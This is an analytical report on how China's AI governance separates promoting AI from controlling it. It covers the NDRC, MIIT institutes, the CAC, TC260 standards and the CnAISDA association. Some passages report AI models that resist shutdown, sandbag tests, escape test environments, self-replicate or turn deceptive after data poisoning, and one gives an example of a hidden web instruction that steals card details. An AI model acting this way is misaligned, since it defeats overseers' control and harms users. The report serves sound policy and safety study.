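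Both funds add to an older system of government venture capital. Such funds invested $912 billion in a decade, 23 percent of it (about $210 billion) in AI-related firms, according to SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*. That 23 percent went to 1.4 million firms, an average of $150,000 each, so the definition of "AI-related" must be loose.

MOST's contribution is harder to measure. Sheehan describes it as a key funder of major national research projects but doesn't put a figure on its AI spending. The five-year plan calls for research spending to grow by more than 7 percent a year, but that target covers every field and includes spending by companies.

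### Why local governments spend so freely

Local governments have given AI companies land, grants and cheap computing power since the national plan of 2017. In 2025 Beijing offered eligible software companies up to 30 million yuan each to build AI services, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Unveils Eight Measures to Boost AI's Support for Real Economy* (2025). Shanghai's economic and information commission invited companies to apply for AI+ projects, aiming for at least 100 technical breakthroughs and 200 model applications by the end of 2027. Liaoning, a province of old heavy industry, aims to have an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027.

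The central government wants China to have a strong AI industry and doesn't much mind where it is, but provincial leaders need some of it in their own provinces. The Carnegie Endowment attributes the rush of local projects after DeepSeek's success partly to political incentives, since provincial authorities want to attract investment and show that they are competent. The authorities went ahead despite billions of dollars of debt.

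Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a consultancy, writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet official targets, often without regard for the local power supply or for whether anyone needed them. This seems to have led to wasteful duplication. For example, if three neighbouring provinces each spend 1 billion yuan on a data centre when there is only enough demand for one, the country wastes 2 billion yuan, but all three provinces can report a new data centre.

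The multitask problem arises within promotion itself. Higher officials could count data centres more easily than they could judge their usefulness, so the officials below them built data centres. This makes the theory's prediction about safety more believable, since the harm a safety official prevents is even harder to observe than an idle data centre.

The central government has been trying to regain control. Schaefer reads the five-year plan's call for "orderly" construction as a sign that central planners want to decide where capacity goes. Zhu reports in *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap* that the NDRC had already promised in August 2025 to prevent "disorderly competition" in AI and to regulate how local governments attract investment. The NDRC, the country's main promoter of AI, imposes these limits on promotion to prevent waste, so they wouldn't stop a province from subsidising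 a dangerous product that sold well.

### The National Data Administration and the CAC's own promotion

Promotion is most clearly separated from regulation in data, which AI companies need for training. In 2023, the National Data Administration took over some of the CAC's promotional work in order to make data more productive. According to the March 2023 reform plan, this included planning for a "Digital China" and coordinating smart cities. The CAC kept its powers over data security, so the National Data Administration may now tell a company to share more data while the CAC tells it that it has shared too much.

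The two bodies also have different superiors, since the new data administration answers to the NDRC. The five-year plan calls for a national register of data resources, a system for registering property rights in data and a national data market, and leaders can measure progress on all three. As Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict, separation lets leaders press the data administration hard for results without tempting the people who enforce data security to neglect that work.

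The CAC still has some interest in promotion. The Chinese name of its parent commission pairs cybersecurity with "informatisation" (信息化), which means spreading digital technology. The AI+ document also calls for more use of AI in governing cyberspace, including tools that identify information precisely, which gives the CAC a reason to want better models. The CAC has also taken on some promotional work in the agent guidelines and the sandbox for AI companions.

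None of this requires the CAC to make the AI industry grow, and the AI+ document doesn't give it an adoption target. The document does include a request for officials to "optimize" security assessment and filing, in a paragraph mostly about finance and legislation. That probably puts some pressure on the CAC to keep filing quick and convenient. The CAC doesn't publish a budget, so outsiders can't tell how much staff time it devotes to promotion.

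### Safety tasks and safety money

The promotion plans contain safety tasks, which the table compares with the numerical targets in the same documents. The last row covers a plan for international cooperation that the NDRC released in July 2026 and Yicai published in full.

| Plan | Numerical targets for promotion | Safety tasks | Money or deadline for the safety tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI+ | 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | Reduce risks from opaque models, false answers and bias; set up monitoring, warnings and emergency response | None |
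| Five-year plan, chapters on digital development | Digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 | Strengthen algorithm registration and security assessment; manage AI risks over a system's whole life | None beyond the plan's own end date |
| AI + Manufacturing, statement of aims | Three to five general models in deep use and 1,000 model companies by 2027 | "Comprehensively enhance" safety governance | No money; the same 2027 date as the numerical targets |
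| NDRC's AI cooperation plan | None | Share information on cyber threats; cooperate in emergencies; prevent misuse; study how to make AI safer | None |

None of the cooperation plan's eight parts has a numerical target, so the lack of one for safety isn't a sign of neglect. The government did set numerical targets in the other three documents, but for adoption and growth. In 2027, officials will be able to tell whether the country reached the 70 percent target in AI+, but they will be less sure whether it has built an adequate warning system, because the document doesn't describe one.

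The NDRC coordinates both the adoption targets and the safety tasks in AI+. This dual mandate is small and weak, since the document gives the NDRC no new power to inspect or punish companies. But it could still lead to neglect of the safety tasks if other agencies expect the NDRC to follow up on them and the NDRC is busy with the adoption targets.

These documents don't include a figure for China's spending on AI safety, and the government may pay for such work under headings like cybersecurity, standards or research grants. Even a reliable total would be hard to interpret, because promotion involves buildings and chips while safety mostly involves people. A safety institute that employed 300 specialists at 1 million yuan each a year would be large, but its budget of 300 million yuan would equal only about 0.04 percent of the 800 billion yuan a year that the NDRC expects to go into computing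 networks.

A government total would also leave out what companies spend. Developers do much of the testing for filing themselves, so the companies that the CAC regulates pay a large part of the cost of control.

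## Testing and standards institutes that serve both aims

Most of the test methods and pass marks behind China's AI rules come from institutes, committees and laboratories below the ministries. These bodies employ many of the people in China who know how to test a model, and most of the bodies also help the industry grow. The CAC and MIIT have different superiors but could both be getting technical advice from the same people.

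| Body | Overseer or backer | Work that promotes AI | Work that limits harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | MIIT | Industry research; hosting the industry alliance | Safety tests, standards, company pledges |
| Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance | CAICT, its host | Competitions, training, help for chosen companies | Safety guides and pledges |
| China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID) | MIIT | Policy advice and consulting | Software testing |
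| MIIT's AI standards committee | MIIT | Standards for industrial use | Standards on AI risk |
| National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre | MIIT | Help with industrial compliance | Safety benchmark |
| TC260 | Standards administration; CAC guidance | Little | Security standards |
| CNCERT | CAC | Little | Incident response |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State backing | Building models | Tests for extreme risks |
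| Beijing Academy of AI | State backing | Building models | Model evaluation |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Beijing's economy and IT bureau | Support for "robust development" | Safety research and tests |

### MIIT's institutes and the industry alliance

CAICT plays a central role in national AI standards, safety tests and company safety pledges, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In the preface to CAICT's January 2026 report on AI safety governance, its researchers describe AI+ as a "flywheel" in which innovation leads to new uses, which lead to more innovation. They argue that the industry can keep growing only with a "safety core" inside it.

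That argument is a good one for faults that customers notice, such as a factory system that keeps stopping the production line, but it is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. A company can sell many copies of a model that also helps criminals break into other people's networks.

CAICT does look beyond ordinary product faults. A report summarised in AI Safety in China has a category of "frontier risks", which includes models that resist being aligned with human wishes and models that become self-aware. CAICT's example of self-awareness is a conversation between AI agents in a non-human language. This is poor evidence, since computers have always exchanged data in forms that people can't read. The same report includes CAICT's security tests of coding models, published in full for the first time. Until then, MIIT and the companies presumably knew more about the results than the public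 did.

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance began as a way to promote AI development. Luong and Arnold (2021), in *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, found that institutions led by the NDRC, MOST, MIIT and the CAC set it up in October 2017 to help carry out that year's national AI plan. Of the 567 members it listed in 2020, 511 were companies, but state-owned companies and government bodies held nearly half of the vice-chair posts. The alliance also helped the government choose which companies to support. For example, the winner of its 2018 medical AI competition received 500,000 yuan in cash, 6 million in research subsidies over three years and 20 million in investment from a state-backed fund.

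These figures are old, and the alliance has since taken on more safety work. It released the companies' safety pledge of December 2024. In 2026 its safety committee published a guide to the safe use of OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets an AI model run commands, open files and control a browser on a user's computer. AIIA (2026) lists CAICT and Tencent's cloud business among the main writers. Chinese cloud companies generally offer to host such programs, so Tencent probably stood to gain if the guide made customers feel safe enough to use them. Tencent also had practical experience of what goes wrong with them.

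An alliance that awards prizes and collects safety pledges could make its support conditional on good behaviour, or it could be lenient with companies it has already backed. The membership list and the prize money are not enough to tell which it does.

CCID, another large MIIT institute, advises the ministry on industrial policy, does consulting and has a software testing centre. MIIT also set up an AI standards committee of its own in December 2024, with CAICT as its secretariat. The committee's work includes datasets, large models, industrial applications and risk. MIIT's institutes can therefore advise it on an industry plan, write standards for that industry and test the products.

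In July 2026 another MIIT institute, the National Industrial Information Security Development Research Centre, started work on a safety benchmark, a common set of tests for comparing models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that it will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. Software will test models with large numbers of unusual inputs, under human oversight. The centre is also recruiting companies to help build the benchmark, so some of them may help write tests that are later used on their own models.

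The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as the national standard that companies use for filing with the CAC. This is unlikely to be a coincidence. The centre says it wants to support industrial compliance, so companies may use the benchmark to practise for the CAC's test. This would be unobjectionable as long as the centre didn't also conduct the test. But if the CAC accepted the centre's scores without checking them, an institute of the industry ministry would in effect decide who passes.

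None of the six dimensions is about dangerous abilities such as hacking, although "robustness" or "trustworthiness" could be interpreted broadly enough to include some of them. The benchmark therefore seems likely to have the same main gap as the filing tests.

### TC260 and the incident centre

The CAC works most closely with MIIT's institutes in TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee. An agenda published by SESEC (2026), a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards, lists Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, as the committee's chairman. MIIT's China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI) serves as the secretariat.

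CESI also works on promoting AI development. According to SESEC, CESI officials presented the progress of the country's general AI standards subcommittee and its 2026 priorities at a subcommittee meeting. The priorities carried over from 2025 included benchmarks for computing power, advice on choosing large models, and protocols for AI agents. A secretariat has some influence over wording and timing because it sends out drafts for comment, though it can't overrule its chairman.

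In spring 2026 TC260 set up WG9, a working group on AI security. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) reports that the group had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese branches of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. More than 200 organisations attended its second full meeting in May, where the group discussed 16 proposed standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

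Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs WG9. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Sheehan calls the laboratory "one of the more safety-pilled organizations in China", meaning that its people take extreme risks seriously. Zhou's appointment gives them a way to address those risks in technical standards. It also puts the head of an organisation that builds models in charge of the group that writes safety standards for such models.

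Two of WG9's projects would produce mandatory standards, whereas the main standard for filing is not mandatory. One covers AI companions, and the group's leaders expect approval in April 2027, about nine months after the CAC's rules on companions took effect. The other covers agents on phones, computers and cloud services. It would require human intervention in high-risk operations, records of what the agent did, and a way to shut it down in an emergency.

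The CAC proposed the agent standard, and China Mobile, a state-owned company that invests heavily in computing power, is leading the drafting. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent was unclear, the technology was immature, and binding rules might hold back innovation. Here the dispute between promoting AI and controlling it is taking place inside a safety committee. If the final text made emergency shutdown optional, for example, that would suggest the objectors had won an important point.

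International standards also serve both aims. China has led the development of 78 international AI standards, according to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026). Forty-nine help particular sectors, such as manufacturing and city management, use AI. The other 29 cover matters common across sectors, including data governance and security.

CNCERT, the CAC's incident response centre, is closer to a pure control body. In September 2025, TC260 published a guide for responders on classifying and handling AI incidents, but AI Safety in China notes that the guide mentions frontier risks only briefly.

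Even CNCERT has ties to the industry, having founded the World Internet Conference with Alibaba, Tencent and others, according to World Internet Conference (2026). But this doesn't make CNCERT responsible for those companies' growth, and an incident centre has good reasons to know the companies whose incidents it handles. If ties like this counted, nearly every technical body in China would appear to combine development and safety roles.

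### Three versions of the AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260's best-known AI document is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which classifies AI risks and suggests how to address them. The committee released version 1.0 in September 2024 to help implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). It has published a new version every September since.

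*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) lists research laboratories, universities, Alibaba and Huawei as contributors to version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, alongside TC260 and CNCERT. TC260 again worked under the CAC's guidance on version 3.0. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre among the bodies that helped write it, and says companies also took part.

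| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main focus | Flaws in AI and risks in its use | More on jobs, ethics, open models and weapons | Agents, robots and automated cyberattacks |
| Loss of control | Future AI might gain resources, copy itself and seek power | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first | Models have already resisted shutdown and escaped tests |
| Notable additions | – | Risk grading; emergency stops | A risk management framework for agents |

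Version 3.0 sorts risks into three classes. "Inherent" risks come from faults in models, algorithms, data or computing facilities. "Application" risks come from using AI badly or maliciously. "Derivative" risks are wider effects on society and the environment, including the possibility that AI escapes human control. Officials should then grade a risk by where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. By that method, a model that writes dialogue for a small video game needs fewer safeguards than the same model running a power station.

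TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes four kinds of risk in agents. An agent may have more permissions than it needs, misunderstand its goal, use a tool that an attacker has tampered with, or store false information in its memory. If a hotel's web page contains a hidden instruction to send card details to a thief, an agent booking a room with the user's card could send them, whereas a chatbot that obeyed could only print something foolish.

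The treatment of loss of control has changed more than that of any other subject. Version 1.0 said only that a future loss of control couldn't be ruled out. Version 2.0 added a principle of preventing it, and an expert commentary on the CAC's website linked loss of control to threats to human survival, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

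Version 3.0 moves part of the loss-of-control problem into the class of inherent faults. It cites industry reports of models that disabled a shutdown script, deliberately did badly on tests, or broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. It also warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and could develop faster than people can predict. This is a large change in two years. Officials have much better reason to test for loss of control if they regard it as a fault in existing products than if they regard it as a distant possibility.

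Version 3.0 also lists a foreign ban on supplying chips among the inherent safety risks, so here too *anquan* includes a kind of safety that a government can improve by promoting development.

The framework opens with the usual doctrine that development and safety have equal weight, with promoting innovation as the "first task" (第一要务) and preventing risk as the "starting point and goal" (出发点和落脚点). Version 1.0 used the same formula. The next principle comes nearest to reconciling these aims, calling for tolerance of new technology but a strict "bottom line" on safety. That could mean that officials should allow a product unless it crosses the line. But the principles don't define that line, and a regulator and an industry ministry would argue about where it lies.

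In substance, the document is about control, which the formula doesn't make clear. Almost everything after the formula concerns risks, technical countermeasures and safety advice, and there are no growth targets or subsidies. Bodies close to the CAC wrote most of it.

The framework isn't binding. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar quoted in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says it gives regulators a benchmark they may follow. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does, and some evidence supports this. Four months after version 1.0, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the labelling standards soon came into force. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. WG9's mandatory standard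 for agents would be a bigger step, but it isn't finished.

### Laboratories that build models and test them

The most detailed published tests for extreme risks in China come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institution that also builds the Intern series of models. Its first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covered seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The laboratory used a "yellow line" as an early warning and a "red line" for risks it considered intolerable. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or uncontrolled research. Some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication.

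The laboratory repeated and extended some of this work in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). It tested eight Chinese models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-max and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and five American models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Area | What the researchers did | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Set models hacking puzzles and had them attack simulated networks | On the puzzles, models solved easy and medium tasks but failed those that needed long plans |
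| Persuasion | Had models try to change other models' opinions | Newer reasoning models were much more persuasive; extra training cut the shift in opinion by up to 62 percent |
| Deception | Mixed a small share of bad examples into training data | A share of 1 to 5 percent was enough to cause dishonesty on unrelated subjects |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Let agents build up their own memories and tools | Agents kept taking unsafe shortcuts, and written warnings gave only superficial protection |

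In a fifth set of tests, the researchers threatened agents with shutdown and checked whether they would copy themselves to other machines. They also watched agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and found that talking to one another there didn't seem to make the agents less safe.

The deception result matters most for regulation because companies preparing to file with the CAC can accept a source of training data if no more than 5 percent of it is illegal or unhealthy. That limit and the laboratory's figure measure different things, since the laboratory used examples chosen to mislead a model, and filing also requires companies to filter the data afterwards. Still, a small percentage of bad data may do more damage than its size suggests.

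The finding that models can't manage long hacking attacks now offers little reassurance. The researchers finished testing on 31 January 2026. In August, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports.

None of the 13 models in this report was the laboratory's own, so it wasn't assessing its own work. The models came from rivals, which could bias it towards harsh scores, but the published scores cover both American and Chinese models, and other researchers can retest most of them. A more serious limit is that the laboratory chose from models that were already available, so tests of this kind can warn the public about a model but come too late to stop its release.

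The Beijing Academy of AI has a similar mix of roles. It built the Wu Dao language models and runs FlagEval, a platform for evaluating other organisations' models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the academy as a hub for technical AI development in the capital. The academy, the Shanghai laboratory and CAICT are all members of CnAISDA.

Beijing's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology supervises the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, according to Beijing Normal University, one of the institute's partners. On paper, this puts an office that promotes industry in charge of a safety body. The institute's stated purpose is to promote the "robust development" and responsible use of AI through safety research. Its partners also include CAICT and several companies.

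The Beijing institute's research looks more academic than that. Its dean is Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In February 2026, Zeng and others published *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for extreme risks. Of the 21 authors, 20 list the institute as an affiliation, and 17 of those 20 also list a laboratory at the Academy. That second affiliation may protect them if the bureau dislikes their findings, but how much depends on who pays their salaries, which the author list doesn't show.

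### Testers with a stake in the result

An institute can please its ministry or protect its own products without hiding bad results, by choosing easier tests. A benchmark that leaves out hacking can't show that a model is too good at hacking, even if the staff run the benchmark honestly.

An institute's affiliation only partly predicts these choices. The benchmark from MIIT's research centre stays close to the existing filing risks, as one might expect from an industry ministry. But CAICT, also under MIIT, writes about models that resist human control, and a laboratory that builds models has published the tests that the official system lacks. The interests of an institute's staff seem to matter as well as those of its supervisor.

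The usual reply to the worry is that nobody else could do the work. Testing an advanced model takes computing power and engineers who have built similar systems, and in China both are mostly in companies and state-backed laboratories. Even evaluators outside the state depend on them. Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise in Beijing, worked with the Shanghai laboratory on the framework behind its tests. In November 2026 it published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues), which covers models that anyone can download. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.AI, a company that makes such models.

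Concordia AI also runs its own risk monitor, which provides a second public assessment. The headlines in its *AI Safety in China* are less reassuring than the Shanghai laboratory's early results. In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

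The reply is right about China today, but a government can change where the expertise is. Britain set up its AI Security Institute inside the government and hired technical staff to test other people's models, and the institute found Kimi K3's escape. China could do the same if it were willing to pay for the engineers and take some of them away from building models. It could also keep using the existing institutes but have every raw result sent directly to the CAC. A body that promotes AI could then run a test without controlling who learns of a failure.

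Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state media that version 3.0 of the framework combines companies' self-assessments, third-party checks, and spot checks by regulators. The spot checks are the most important part, but their effectiveness depends on how many models an institute wrongly passes. Suppose an institute passes 100 models and the CAC retests 10 at random. If the institute wrongly passed 20, the CAC has about a 90 percent chance of picking at least one of them. If it wrongly passed only one, as a favour to an important company, the chance is 10 percent. Random checks can therefore catch a careless institute but will usually miss a single favour, so the CAC would need to retest the few most capable models every time.

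The CAC may not yet be able to test models on its own. In CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology support centre, which helped write the framework, says that China still lacks routine professional tests for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components, and the strength of safety guardrails. If the CAC has to borrow testers from MIIT's institutes to fill these gaps, it will still have the formal power to refuse a model, but much of what it knows about the model will come from people who work for a ministry that promotes AI.

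Organisation charts and membership lists can show who could pressure a tester, but not whether anyone did. A test result that hurt the tester's own supervisor would be better evidence of how independent the tester is. For example, the Beijing institute, which sits under the city's economy bureau, might publish a damaging report on a company the bureau was supporting, and the bureau might let it stand.

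## The China AI Safety and Development Association as a case

Three members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) each do some promotion and some control: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of AI. The other five members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and CCID, the MIIT institute that advises on industrial policy. The members launched the association in Paris on 11 February 2025, at a side event of an international AI summit. The association looks like the most obvious place in China to find promotion and control combined, given its members and the inclusion of both safety and development in its name.

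### The Chinese and English names

The association's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development, drops "research" and replaces "network" with "association". In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) suggest that the founders wanted to emphasise safety to foreigners and development at home. They also suggest that the founders may have chosen "association" to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States, Britain, the EU and seven other members had formed in November 2024.

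The history of the English name supports the idea about foreigners. In September 2024 Zeng Yi, dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, showed a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" in a speech at the United Nations. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) mentions a website from the same month with the English name "China AI Development and Safety Network". The site was anonymous, so it may have belonged to a rival group. Both early names kept the Chinese order, with development before safety. By February 2025 the English name put safety first, and the association's web address was cnaisi.cn, presumably short for "China AI Safety Institute".

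The founders used the new word order inconsistently, though. Tsinghua's English account of the launch, the Institute for AI International Governance's *"China AI Development and Safety Association" Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), puts development first in its headline and safety first in its closing paragraph.

The association's founding initiative, which Singer and colleagues reproduce in Chinese and English, is better evidence because the two versions differ in the same way as the names. The Chinese preamble refers to countries' wish to cooperate on AI "development and safety governance" (发展和安全治理). The English preamble omits development and refers only to "AI safety and governance".

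The preamble also supports the explanation for "association". The Chinese text lists "safety research networks" (安全研究网络) among the kinds of body that countries have set up, and the English text translates this as "associations". But the translators kept "networks" further down, for a proposed international research effort. They seem to have reserved "network" for international groups, which would make sense if they were worried about confusion. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became the association's main public voice, evidently didn't share that worry, since she called the association a "Network" in an English op-ed the day after the launch.

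The founders accepted the overlap in Chinese. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (2024) used the same word, 网络 ("network"), for the international group in *人工智能安全研究所国际网络会议前瞻*.

The Party's development-and-security doctrine explains why the association's name has two aims, and DigiChina calls the pairing unsurprising for that reason. The doctrine also explains the order in the Chinese name, because the stock slogan puts development first. That order is therefore weak evidence that the founders rank development above safety. The English name puts safety first, and the best available explanation is its foreign audience.

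A second network that Zeng helped to launch, in 2025, suggests that Chinese translators don't make such changes out of habit. Its Chinese name has the same pattern, with "governance" in place of "safety". Beijing Normal University gives its English name as the International Research Network on AI Development and Governance, which keeps both the order and the word "network". That network brings together individual researchers, and nobody needed foreign governments to accept it as a safety institute.

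Other governments have also chosen names for political reasons.

| Country | Name of its institute | How the government formed it |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | AI Security Institute (at first AI Safety Institute) | New government body |
| United States | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (at first AI Safety Institute) | New government body |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Coalition of existing institutions |
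| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | Coalition of existing institutions |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Coalition of existing institutions |
| China | China AI Safety and Development Association | Coalition of existing institutions |

The American name, Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is the closest to the Chinese one, because innovation, like development, is something a government promotes. The Trump administration introduced it in June 2025, after Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit that hand-wringing about safety wouldn't win the AI future. The institute lost "safety" from its name but kept many of its core functions and largely the same work, so having "development" in the Chinese association's name needn't change its work either.

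### The six points of the founding initiative

At the launch, the association presented an "Initiative on Promoting International Cooperation on AI Safety and Inclusive Development". Its six points give unequal weight to safety and inclusive development, although the title presents them as equal aims.

| Point | Main proposals | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Global framework | The UN as the central forum, with safety institutes sharing good practice; means to curb dangerous models | Safety |
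| 2. Misuse | Joint action against disinformation and against terrorists and criminals who use AI | Safety |
| 3. Substantial risks | Scientific agreement on red lines; early warning of catastrophic or existential risks; more safety research | Safety |
| 4. Transparency | Shared information on safety standards, regulation and research | Safety |
| 5. Technical safeguards | International research networks; expert panels to identify and assess risks | Safety |
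| 6. Capacity building | Help for developing countries with infrastructure, safety testing and AI strategy | Both |

Five of the initiative's six points concern safety, and the sixth, on building infrastructure abroad, combines safety and development. In the Chinese text, the purpose of this infrastructure is to improve developing countries' ability to govern AI safety (安全治理能力), although a data centre built for that purpose would also help their AI industries grow. Nothing in the initiative concerns promoting AI inside China.

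The third point is the most striking, because other governments were losing interest in such risks. When France and India announced their institutes in January 2025, neither discussed whether advanced AI might be hard to control. The English version of the point is also stronger than the Chinese. It calls for "early warning thresholds" for dangerous systems, while the Chinese calls only for early warnings (预警). A threshold requires someone to decide in advance how capable a model may become, for example at designing a pathogen, before a warning is issued.

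The first point, a call for the means to stop people from distributing dangerous models, could be awkward for Chinese companies. Many of China's best models have open weights that anyone can download, and nobody can recall the copies after release. In her op-ed Fu defended open models against Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who has warned about their dangers. She accepted that they may be easier to misuse but argued that openness makes their faults easier to find. This is reasonable for ordinary faults, but finding a fault doesn't remove it from the copies that criminals already have.

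The initiative commits the association to very little. It contains no budget, no deadline and no promise by the eight members to test anything, and most of its requests are addressed to governments and the international community.

### How the association came about

There is little public record of the association's origins, so much of this account depends on interviews. According to Sheehan, the Biden administration was preparing in 2024 to host the first meeting of the international network of safety institutes, and China didn't want to be left out. Foreign AI policy contacts told the Chinese that China would need its own safety institute even to be considered for an invitation. Some leading Chinese experts who cared about safety then began pressing the government to create one.

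The public record fits this account well. China signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. But it wasn't among the governments that agreed in Seoul in May 2024 to build a network of institutes, or among the ten founding members when the network met in San Francisco that November. A few Chinese experts attended some of the San Francisco meetings as individuals. The timing of invitations also seems to have mattered to Beijing. Sheehan reports that Chinese leaders thought Britain had invited them to Bletchley at the last minute, and that they sent a more senior delegation to Paris after an early invitation from France.

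Chinese enthusiasm for an institute was already visible in June 2024, so fear of exclusion can't be the whole explanation. At a Beijing Academy of AI conference that month, several Chinese panellists responded warmly when Max Tegmark, an American physicist who campaigns on AI risk, raised the subject. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in the same month. The prospect of exclusion probably gave people who already wanted an institute a better argument with officials.

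DigiChina raised other possible reasons for China's absence from San Francisco. The organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Both reasons fit Sheehan's account, and the second would help explain why months of rumours passed without an announcement.

The evidence that agencies competed to control the new body is weaker. Sheehan heard that parts of the bureaucracy fought over it through the late summer and autumn of 2024, but he doesn't name them. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues describe rival groups that set up institutes in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites that claimed to represent a Chinese safety institute. This is good evidence that institutes competed, but not that national ministries were behind them. Beijing's economy bureau does, however,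 supervise the institute that Zeng leads.

The two accounts aren't fully independent either, since Singer and colleagues thank Sheehan for comments on their drafts. Still, one would expect a coalition of eight if no competitor could win outright. Geopolitechs, a technology policy newsletter whose author attended events at the Paris summit, gives a similar impression. The author thinks the pairing of safety and development may simply reflect a lack of unified leadership on AI safety, or a government that hadn't decided what it wanted.

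### Who stands behind it

Sheehan and others were told that the association is under the NDRC, though it isn't formally part of the government. This claim matters most for judging whether the association combines AI development with AI safety, because the NDRC is China's main promoter of AI.

In June 2025 Singer and colleagues could say only that the NDRC was possibly the department that had supported the association. A month later Huo Fupeng, who runs the NDRC's Center for Innovation-Driven Development, spoke at the association's session of the World AI Conference in Shanghai. He said that several institutions had set up the association "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) calls this the first public confirmation by an official. The NDRC is the most likely patron, because the government chose Huo to speak rather than someone from MIIT or the CAC.

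Neither Huo's remark nor Sheehan's report makes clear what being "under" the NDRC involves. The NDRC might approve the association's plans and choose its leaders, or it might only have endorsed its creation and sent a speaker. A published appointment or a line in the NDRC's budget would settle this.

MIIT is the other candidate. It oversees two of the eight members, CAICT and CCID. At the Paris launch, the head of one of MIIT's AI laboratories spoke about AI in farming, business and health care. Singer and colleagues found CCID the most surprising member because it had played only a small part in international AI policy. They suggest that it may provide support services, as it does for more than 20 industry bodies, or represent development among members who care more about safety.

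None of the eight members belongs to the CAC, the main regulator, and the members don't include TC260 or CNCERT, the bodies through which the CAC handles standards and incidents. The CAC has another route to foreign experts through the World Internet Conference, which it hosts. In March 2026 Zeng chaired a symposium on frontier AI and its safety risks, which an AI committee of the conference held in Beijing. More than 50 experts took part and discussed the outline of a report on understanding and governing those risks. China therefore has at least two channels for talking to foreigners about extreme risks, one close to the NDRC and the other close to the CAC, and Zeng takes part in both.

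### Staff, money and the British comparison

When Singer and colleagues published their study, the association had no visible staff, research team or budget of its own. It used Tsinghua's address and telephone number, and its website was only in English. AI Frontiers described the same situation in October 2025. No sign of funding or legal registration seems to have appeared since. In July 2026 the association still called itself a "collaborative network" that brings together its members' resources.

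At the other extreme, Britain's AI Security Institute had an annual budget of £50 million (about $68 million) and more than 100 full-time staff, according to the 2025 comparison by Singer and colleagues. It tests models for abilities that could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. It also studies "safety cases", which are developers' structured arguments that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The institute provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by experts from many countries. One of the report's writers, Kwan Yee Ng, is from Concordia AI, which isn't a member of the Chinese association.

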